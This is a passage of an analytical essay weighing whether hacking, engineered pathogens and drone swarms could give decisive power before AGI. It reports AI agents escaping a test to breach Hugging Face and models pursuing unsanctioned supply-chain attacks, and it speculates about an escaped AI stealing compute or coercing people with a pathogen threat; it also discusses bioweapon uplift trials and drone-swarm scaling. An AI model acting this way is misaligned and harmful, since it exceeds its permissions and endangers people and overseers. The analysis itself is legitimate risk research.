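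Astra's refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker, so the other safeguards, which include suspending accounts, matter a great deal. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once.

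### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. OpenAI, the research non-profit METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published reports on the breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

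AISI also had an incident during a routine cyber test, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack without being asked. This kind of attack involves tampering with software or services that other people rely on. Agents in the test acted against real people and organisations.

OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In an OpenAI test based partly on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A model that behaves well in one setting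 can evidently behave badly in another, and OpenAI has warned that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable.

Criminals and spies are also using AI agents. In November Google's security researchers described a system called exploit_agent, which they found on a server its operator had left exposed. It examines new patches to find the flaws they fix, writes an exploit and launches it, without a person directing each step. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that this was the first time Google had seen attackers automate the whole sequence. The operator seems to have been interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites, so the targets were fairly modest.

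Other attacks reached more important organisations:

- On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available AI tool that attackers had used since August against financial firms, governments, energy companies and others. The bureau said it lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).
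- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, as The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports.
- In August attackers exploited two flaws in a widely used print server. One campaign hit hundreds of organisations four days after the flaws became public, and the attacker probably used AI, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

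In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters". Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. A single month is weak evidence of a trend, though, and the count doesn't show how many of these attacks involved AI.

So far the agents have mostly made familiar attacks faster. They still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and Google finds that they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded in every attempt at a simulated network attack but in only 52% of its attempts at evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many AI-written exploits also don't work. After two patches were released in October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, and defenders had to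 check them all.

### Attack against defence

An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But the defender can examine a program before releasing it, has its full source code, and can remove a flaw for every future user at once. If AI makes flaws easy to find, it's not obvious which side gains more.

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so speed matters a great deal once the patch comes out. The table compares two invented patching speeds, one where half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the patch every 30 days and one where half receive it every three days. For each speed, it shows the share of machines still vulnerable when the first attack arrives.

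| Time until the attack | Still vulnerable, slow patching | Still vulnerable, fast patching |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 25% | Almost none |
| 4 days | 91% | 40% |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 99% |

When defenders patch slowly, attackers gain a lot by cutting the time between a flaw becoming public and their attack from 60 days to four, but very little by cutting it further to an hour. Fast patching helps considerably against an attack that comes after four days, but against one that comes within an hour, defenders need other protection, such as time to patch before the flaw becomes public.

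Some machines never receive a patch. Hospitals, factories and water companies often keep equipment for decades, sometimes after its maker has stopped supporting it, and may be unable to switch it off for an update. *AI and Cheap Weapons* leaves open whether attack or defence wins when both sides use AI, but predicts that attackers will have the advantage against old, poorly patched systems that people depend on.

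The best evidence for the defence is Glasswing, a programme that gave selected defenders early access to powerful AI. *The Dangers of LLMs* (2026), an essay from July, credits it with fixing thousands of vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them. The essay compares this to the Y2K problem, which caused little trouble in 2000 because programmers had spent years repairing the software. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers have similarly used frontier models to look for mistakes in their own cloud systems. After its tests, OpenAI also asked Astra to write patches for the flaws it had found.

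The essay argues that defenders gained in this field mainly because they got the models first. That advantage is temporary, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring, and nobody can recall the copies. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match Astra between January and April 2027.

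A few months may be enough to repair a browser, because a handful of companies make nearly all browsers and can update them automatically. Replacing the control systems in thousands of power stations and waterworks would take far longer. The spread of AI hacking is therefore likely to make the most modern software safer and much of the old infrastructure more exposed.

### The three tests and strategic advantage

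Software attacks do best on the second and third tests for a powerful technology. They need hardly any labour or material. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at its simulated company network. Criminals sell stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to TechRadar, so an attempt of that size would cost $10 to $2,500. Almost all the work is thinking, and the delay for experiments and production, d in the earlier argument, is close to zero.

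Scale is the weak point. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has said that it isn't "misplaced" to compare frontier AI to "digital nuclear weapons". Past attacks have done far less damage than nuclear weapons:

- Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of that particular plant.
- In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand.
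- In 2017 the NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost roughly $10 billion.

None of these attacks killed large numbers of people. To cause ten million deaths, Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, an attacker would probably have to do something like shut down a large country's electricity for months, which would also stop water pumps, heating and food deliveries. An attacker can switch off a power station through its software, but keeping a country's power off for months usually means destroying hard-to-replace equipment at many sites. Plants differ, so the attacker has to study each one.

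The record of past attacks may be a poor guide because it comes from a time when skilled hackers were scarce, whereas a thousand copies of an AI could study a thousand industrial plants at the same time. A model can sometimes complete an attack on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system, but that doesn't prove it could cause lasting damage to a real one. OpenAI's threat scenarios for Astra include disruption of critical infrastructure, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Each would be a disaster, but none would necessarily kill millions of people.

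Hacking may be more useful for gaining resources than for killing. Criminals already break into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI models, and in the worst cases the victims' bills have reached $1 million. An escaped AI could get computing power the same way, as it does in several takeover stories. With more resources, it could succeed with a less powerful weapon. However, the theft shows up on the victim's bill and owners can cancel stolen credentials, so an AI that is poor at hiding would struggle to keep what it takes.

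The evidence so far suggests that breaking into software doesn't give an attacker a major strategic advantage by itself, let alone a decisive one. It comes closer to doing so as people connect more physical machines to networks, such as the humanoid robots that the AI hacks in the scenario by Hendrycks and colleagues. If millions of capable robots and armed drones ran on a few shared software systems, a single flaw could matter much more than it would today.

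### Whether a dangerous technology has already come before AGI

The answer depends on how dangerous the technology has to be:

| Standard | Have AI systems met it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into small, weakly defended networks without help | Yes, by April 2026 | AISI's simulations, and later the attacks that Google described |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement, by September 2026 | Attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
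| Damage or control on the scale of a state, with little labour and material | Probably not | No AI attack has come close |
| A major strategic advantage in Sotala's sense | No sign of it yet | Past cyberattacks have killed few people |

The answer also depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI must do nearly all cognitive work, Astra seems to fall short because it is weak at ordinary business tasks. In that case, AI systems have met the first two standards before AGI. If Greg Brockman was right in September that AGI had arrived, AGI came at about the same time as the Critical level. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had already shown that it could take over a weakly defended network.

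This supports the ordering argument. Models became very good at a dangerous skill while remaining mediocre at much ordinary work, as premise 6 predicts. No long period of laboratory work or manufacturing followed, which is consistent with premise 7's requirement that none be needed. If "powerful" covers serious crime and espionage, this confirms that a powerful technology can precede AGI, but hacking has not yet provided an example of a technology that rivals the destructive power of a state.

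However, these are general language models, not specialised hacking programs. If Yudkowsky is right that difficult skills share a common basis, the progress that made them good at hacking will also improve the skills they still lack, and AGI may follow too soon for people to replace much old infrastructure.

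## Engineered pathogens

A pathogen that spreads well could certainly kill millions of people, which an AI that is good at hacking would struggle to do. But hacking can be done almost entirely on a computer, while making a pathogen requires laboratory work, and it is unclear whether AI can get anyone through that work. By 2026 language models were beating virologists at written questions about experiments, and a specialised model had designed working viruses. In the one large trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, it made little difference, but the models were from mid-2025.

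### How harm outgrows effort

A pathogen copies itself in the people it infects, and they pass it on. If each infected person infects two others after five days, a single case leads to more than 10 million in 23 rounds of infection, or just under four months. An attacker who infected 1,000 people at the start would reach the same total only 50 days sooner. In practice the growth slows as people become immune or stay at home, but the damage still depends little on how much of the pathogen the attacker starts with. With bombs, doing a thousand times the damage takes roughly a thousand times as many bombs.

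Natural diseases show how much harm a pathogen can do. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is above Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths for a catastrophe.

A pathogen has to be contagious to pass the scale test in this way. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations. The FBI concluded that the sender was a microbiologist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, so the attacker had as much skill and as good a supply of material as almost anyone. The death toll stayed at five because anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person.

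Deliberate attacks of any kind are rare. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a study that found biological agents in only 0.02% of terrorist attacks. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit that studies large-scale risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Those who do seldom have deep biological expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will supply that expertise and that one of them will eventually use it to kill millions.

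### A model that designs viruses

Manheim also said that "AI bio is not one thing," and it involves two very different kinds of system. Chatbots explain what biologists already know, so they mainly increase the number of people who could attempt to engineer a pathogen. Biological design models produce new molecules or genomes, which mainly expands what a trained scientist could make. These design models are narrow systems in the strictest sense, since they can't hold a conversation or plan a project.

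The clearest example is *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and the Arc Institute. The researchers used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The models learn to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. The researchers used a well-studied natural bacteriophage as the template.

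The team built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 (about 5%) worked, according to CAS, a chemical information service. The working designs were more than damaged copies of the template that happened to survive. Some differed considerably from any known virus, and a mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the template, which a comparable mixture of natural viruses failed to do.

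This is good evidence for premise 5, that a powerful technology takes competence in fewer fields than AGI does. Evo 1 and Evo 2 have no competence in most subjects, yet they helped to make something that no engineer could have written by hand. They also needed fewer resources than a leading chatbot. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model can do such work if its training data are good enough, so limits on computing power would do little to restrain it.

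Designing a virus that threatens people would still be much harder than designing one that infects bacteria. The template's genome has only about 5,400 letters, while a coronavirus has about 30,000. CAS expects that as genomes get longer, the number of designs to build and test will rise much faster than the cost of modelling. As a rough illustration, suppose every stretch of a genome is equally likely to contain a fatal mistake. If 5% of designs work at 5,400 letters, only about one in ten million would work at 30,000. Better models would raise that fraction, perhaps by a lot, but until then no laboratory can build ten million genomes.

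Testing may be a harder problem. The researchers could put each virus in a dish of bacteria and soon see whether it killed them. No similar test exists for how a new virus would spread through a human population. A designer could measure some things in cells or animals, but would learn the rest only after a release. If AI progresses fastest where it can check its answers, as Yudkowsky suggested, its ability to design human pathogens should lag well behind its ability to design these bacterial viruses. Evo's developers also left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, though another developer could include them.

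### The trial with 153 novices

Written tests make chatbots look alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives these average scores:

- leading human experts: 22%
- novices with help from language models: 28%
- recent language models alone: 55–61%

The novices scored about half as much as recent models did working alone. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models, but it suggests that novices can have access to an expert system without getting expert answers from it.

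Answering a question about an experiment is also much easier than doing the experiment, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

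The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

| Participants who complete the core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
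|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption when they planned the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. Almost everyone had expected both groups to do far better and AI to roughly double the success rate. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, reports that the surprise led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

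With so few successes, the comparison is weak evidence against a moderate effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

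More people succeeded at the separate tasks, and those results look better for the AI. In growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each step except one. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance a little or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than a planned one.

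A gain of 1.4 per task could matter more than it seems to. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that a weapon requires many steps in a row to succeed. Seven steps at 50% each leave a chance of less than 1%. She concludes that help with some of the steps won't change the overall odds much. The same multiplication can work in the attacker's favour, though:

- no AI help: 0.50⁷ ≈ 0.8%
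- AI improves three steps by a factor of 1.42: 0.71³ × 0.50⁴ ≈ 2.2%
- AI improves all seven steps: 0.71⁷ ≈ 9.1%

A modest gain from AI at every step would multiply the chance of finishing by more than ten if the steps were independent, but they aren't, because someone who is clumsy at one step tends to be clumsy at the others. The model that Hong and colleagues used gives only about a 1.3-fold gain for the three core tasks together, and its interval again includes no gain. Olvera's argument therefore depends less on multiplying gains across steps than on her claim that AI helps mainly with planning.

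### Wrong advice and newer models

The effect may have been small because the novices lacked hands-on skill, in which case better chatbots may not help much. But if the novices failed because the chatbots misled them, better chatbots will help. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

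In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND checked this against the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a planning step in one of the core tasks that participants could complete entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong ones and then used them, and only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked.

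In the AI group, 12 of the 56 people (21%) succeeded at that task, or 41% of the 29 who had planned it correctly. The people who planned correctly may also have been more able in the laboratory, so the 41% could overstate how well the others would have done with a correct plan. Still, much of what had looked like a lack of practical skill was the result of bad advice or a bad plan. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

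The trial can't show how much difference that makes in a laboratory. METR notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a related test in which AI agents interpret the raw results of 100 routine laboratory tasks. This skill matters because beginners often can't tell what went wrong, but the test doesn't include a person working at the bench.

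Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because their participants had eight weeks, while a determined group might have years. About 40% of the AI group also never showed the models a picture of their work. On the other hand, Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to work in secret or combine the tasks into a whole project. The first two differences could make the trial understate the risk and the others could make it overstate it, and METR says it isn't known which effect is larger. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps experts. An AI that helped a team of trained biologists to invent something new would be more dangerous than one that helped students to grow cells, and much harder to test.

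### Practical skill and Aum Shinrikyo

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Even moving a drop of liquid accurately depends on speed, angle and temperature, and some students need more than 50 attempts to get it right. She suggests that information is not the main obstacle, since instructions have been published for decades.

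*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) disagrees. Written at SecureBio by people with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, it argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so it is unwise to rely on inexperience for protection. The novice trial gives this some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But almost nobody completed all the core tasks, which is closer to what Olvera would predict.

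Both sides can also cite Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese doomsday cult with several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to make two biological weapons and released what it had made in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died. It also made nerve gas, which it used in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing several people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

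*AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes these failures to a lack of knowledge. For one of its biological weapons, the cult grew a harmless strain used to make vaccines, evidently without understanding how it differed from a lethal one. The nerve gas it released in the subway was too impure to kill on a massive scale. The essay argues that better technical advice would have made the same weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. This explanation has some merit, since a good chatbot might catch an error like choosing the wrong strain in a minute.

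The other reading is that the cult had plenty of knowledge but couldn't put it into practice. Its scientists could read the literature, and they had years and a large budget, but they struggled to produce and spread the weapons they wanted. The impurity of the nerve gas used in the subway is also weak evidence of ignorance. The cult made that gas in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and a chatbot would not have given it more time. The batch it had used earlier in Matsumoto was purer.

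I find the second reading more convincing for the cult as a whole, though the wrong strain is an exception. If a group makes ten different mistakes, it may correct one and still be stopped by the next. But this depends on what the adviser can do. A reference book would have fixed a few of Aum's errors. An AI that watched every experiment through a camera and worked out why each one had failed might have fixed most of them, and companies are trying to build such an AI for honest scientists.

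### What AI companies have concluded

Anthropic and OpenAI judge their own models against written thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. The upper one concerns groups with some expertise and money using new weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters such as Covid-19. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the upper threshold.

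OpenAI's High level for biology, which is similar to Anthropic's lower threshold, applies to a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first treated a product as High in July 2025, as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. Anthropic had tightened its protections two months earlier, also because it could no longer rule out the danger.

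A judgement that a danger can't be ruled out is much weaker than a finding that it exists. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for hacking, it could point to a browser that the model had broken into. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a pathogen, so the companies rely on written tests, exercises with experts and trials on harmless substitutes. METR explains that, until recently, a company could reassure itself by showing that its model did worse than experts on biology tests. That ended in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. The novice trial later suggested that the tests had somewhat exaggerated the danger, but the models it tested are now more than a year old, so the companies' caution still seems right.

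Industry leaders appear to take the danger seriously in private as well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost every AI leader its reporters ask about their worst fear names a killer pathogen. The same article describes a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The survey included every kind of weapon, so the figure is weak evidence about engineered pandemics in particular.

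### The open letter of June 2026

A pathogen designed on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. On 4 June 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked the US Congress to require screening and recordkeeping for DNA synthesis (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The signatories include Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta, as well as executives of companies that sell synthetic DNA.

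They want the law to require these sellers to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify that customers are legitimate and keep records that investigators can use later. Makers of DNA-printing machines would have similar duties. Many of the largest sellers have screened orders voluntarily for years, but a voluntary system leaves other sellers free to opt out.

The letter makes more cautious claims about AI than some of the news coverage did. It calls the evidence on present-day danger "genuinely mixed" and argues that screening would be worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. That probably explains why Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, could sign alongside Altman. The signatories still see a "real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them.

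Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in January. It would have the Secretary of Commerce write rules for sellers of synthetic DNA. By November the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, which adds that biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise".

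The letter matters to the ordering argument because it shows that pathogens have a bottleneck that hacking doesn't. An AI can write an exploit and launch it within the hour, but a genome has to be ordered from a company that might refuse or call the police. Screening is likely to work better against known dangers than against new designs, which may resemble nothing on a list. It is therefore a better defense against the threat from chatbots than against that from design models.

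### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria, the bacterial counterpart of the mould in Clymer's story, would be the most extreme biological weapon scientists have seriously discussed. Many of life's molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and mirror life would use the opposite form from all known organisms.

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all fail to stop a mirror infection. The viruses that normally keep bacteria in check couldn't infect mirror bacteria either. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes how mirror bacteria might fatally infect most people and collapse the food chain by killing plants and insects.

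Nobody has tested any of this, because no mirror organism exists. Mirror bacteria might not find enough to eat, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, but Adamala and colleagues thought a hardy version could probably survive on nutrients that have no handedness. They concluded that, without compelling evidence of safety, mirror organisms "should not be created", and recommended that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells and were giving up their own research.

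Mirror life would be very hard to create. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, but a living cell needs many different ones working together, and nobody has yet built even an ordinary cell entirely from non-living parts. The scientists estimated that the work would take at least a decade and a lot of money. Most of that work is experimental, so mirror life does badly on the second and third tests for a powerful technology, despite its enormous scale.

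That also makes it a poor candidate for arriving before AGI. In the illustrative model of the order of events, the first dangerous technology preceded AGI by about four years on average, and a decade of laboratory work would take longer than that. The AI in Clymer's story finishes in four months, but it is already superhuman at nearly everything. A narrow system with superhuman skill in biology might shorten the decade considerably, as *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and for the results of each experiment before choosing the next.

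Few people would have a use for such a weapon, since it would probably kill whoever released it. The essay suggests three exceptions: a government that wants the ultimate deterrent, a cult that wants the world to end, and an AI, which the pathogen couldn't infect.

### Whether a pathogen can serve a takeoff

A pandemic can be a catastrophe without leading to a takeover, as Covid-19 showed. It killed more people than Sotala's threshold requires, yet the power stations kept running, no major government fell and nobody gained much control. A pathogen would have to be far worse to break human resistance. RAND's researchers thought that even a disease deadly enough to threaten extinction would have difficulty reaching people who isolated themselves.

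To rule the world with a pathogen that severe, a human group would need to protect its own side by secretly making a vaccine and giving it to everyone the group depends on. The weapon may need little labour and material, but millions of doses of vaccine need factories and staff, so the project could again require the resources of a state. Even states have found biological weapons disappointing. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of people working on a secret programme for years and gained no obvious influence from it.

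A pathogen can't infect an AI, but an AI without enough robots would need people to run the electrical grid. It might try to keep them working by threatening to release a pathogen if they stop. This would be the most direct way for a purely destructive technology to give an AI control. But people may not believe the threat without a demonstration, which would give scientists a sample to study. They may also realize that carrying out the threat would cut off the AI's own electricity. The threat is more credible if the AI is more self-sufficient, but then the AI also has less need for human workers.

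Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that any AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

An AI in a takeoff would still need workers or robots after releasing a pathogen, which limits what the pathogen could do for it. That need does not deter a person who only wants to destroy. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, for example, preached that the world was about to end and had no plan for keeping power stations running.

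## Autonomous drones and robots

Armed drones may be much better suited than pathogens to ruling people, because a drone can attack one person and spare the next. Pathogens are a poor tool for this because whoever releases one can't choose whom it infects. By 2026, some drones could steer themselves to a target in the last part of a flight, and Ukraine and Russia were making millions of drones a year. But drones don't copy themselves as pathogens do, so somebody has to build each one.

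### How a swarm could give control

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a ruler with a completely loyal force of drones and robots would no longer depend on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. They also think somebody could seize an automated army through hacking or hidden instructions, or that a leading technology company could build a new one.

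A swarm might also disarm a rival state. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes a hypothetical attacker who hides tiny drones in a city in advance and uses them to kill the people who would order a response. If that failed, the attacker could threaten the city's population instead.

This plan would be weak against most nuclear powers. Small drones can't reach a submarine hiding in the ocean, and British missile submarines carry handwritten orders from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. Controlling an unarmed population looks much easier than disarming a nuclear state.

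### One drone for every person

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for each person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They allow for 10 billion drones, each the size of a large beetle, and a hangar that measures 76 by 180 by 19 metres:

- hangar: 76 × 180 × 19 ≈ 260,000 m³
- drones, at 16 cm³ each: 10 billion × 16 cm³ = 160,000 m³

The drones would fill about 60% of the hangar, but this depends on the size of the beetle. If each drone took up a box of 4 by 4 by 2 cm (32 cm³), the hangar would hold about 8.1 billion of them, still roughly one per person. Neither size leaves much room for shelves or chargers, but a second hangar would provide enough space.

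The estimate shows that such an arsenal would be easy to store. Making it is a different matter:

| Producer | Drones per year | Years to make 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, according to President Zelensky | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Ukraine, independent estimates for 2026 | 5–6 million | 1,700–2,000 |
| Russia, planned for 2026 | 7.3 million | 1,400 |
| China, mostly civilian drones | 2 million | 5,000 |

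Zelensky's figure comes from *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026), and the lower estimates come from Kyiv Post. The Russian figure is a claim by Ukraine's commander-in-chief, reported in Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). It covers only first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. TechRadar gives the Chinese figure and a much lower Russian one of 1.2–1.8 million. Even with the highest figures, the gap is about a thousandfold.

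Ukraine has already achieved an increase of that size once. According to Just Security, its FPV drone production rose from 3,000–5,000 in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, an increase of 600 to 1,000 times. However, it started from almost nothing and could buy motors, batteries and electronics from existing factories, many of them in China. For another thousandfold increase, those suppliers would have to expand too. If Ukraine's output doubled every year from 10 million drones a year, its cumulative production would pass 10 billion in the tenth year.

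The drones would also have to be cheaper. An FPV drone costs $300–400, so 10 billion of them would cost about $3.5 trillion, more than three times what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. An insect-sized drone might be far cheaper, but nobody sells one that could do the job. Engineers have built agile flying robots the size of a bumblebee, though the MIT robot that set a record for agile flight at that scale in 2025 drew its power through a wire.

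Three things would have to improve:

- **Batteries.** A 5-gram drone with a 1.5-gram battery could store about 0.3 watt-hours. At a quarter of a watt per gram, roughly what small quadcopters use, it would fly for about 14 minutes. Somebody would have to carry the swarm to within a few kilometres of its targets.
- **Miniature motors.** With four motors per drone, the swarm would need 40 billion that are tiny, efficient and reliable.
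- **Automated factories.** Making 10 billion drones in a year means finishing more than 300 every second. At one hour of human work per drone, that would take 5 million workers, but at one minute it would take only about 83,000.

Raw materials would be a smaller problem. The batteries for the whole swarm would hold about 3 gigawatt-hours, which the world's battery factories produce in roughly a day. Industry can also produce complicated devices in such numbers, since it makes more than a billion smartphones a year, but a global network of suppliers took many years to reach that scale.

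Controlling a population may require far fewer drones than killing everyone would. One armed drone for every 100 people in a country of 50 million would be 500,000 drones. Ukraine makes that many in about 18 days, if Zelensky is right. The government would also need spares and charging stations, since small drones can't stay in the air for long, but several countries could already afford this.

### What drones could do alone by 2026

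Drones account for over 95% of strikes on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Most of these drones still need a pilot. Radio jamming is the main reason to give them more autonomy, because a drone that can steer itself doesn't crash when it loses the pilot's signal.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot chose a moving car on his screen, waited for the software to lock on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew to the car by itself. Its software can take over for the last 500 metres, a function called terminal guidance.

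AI guidance can greatly reduce the number of drones an army needs. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, found that attacks using it often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine (Breaking Defense, *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, 2025). If we take the middle of each range, the success rate per drone rises from about 12% to about 67%.

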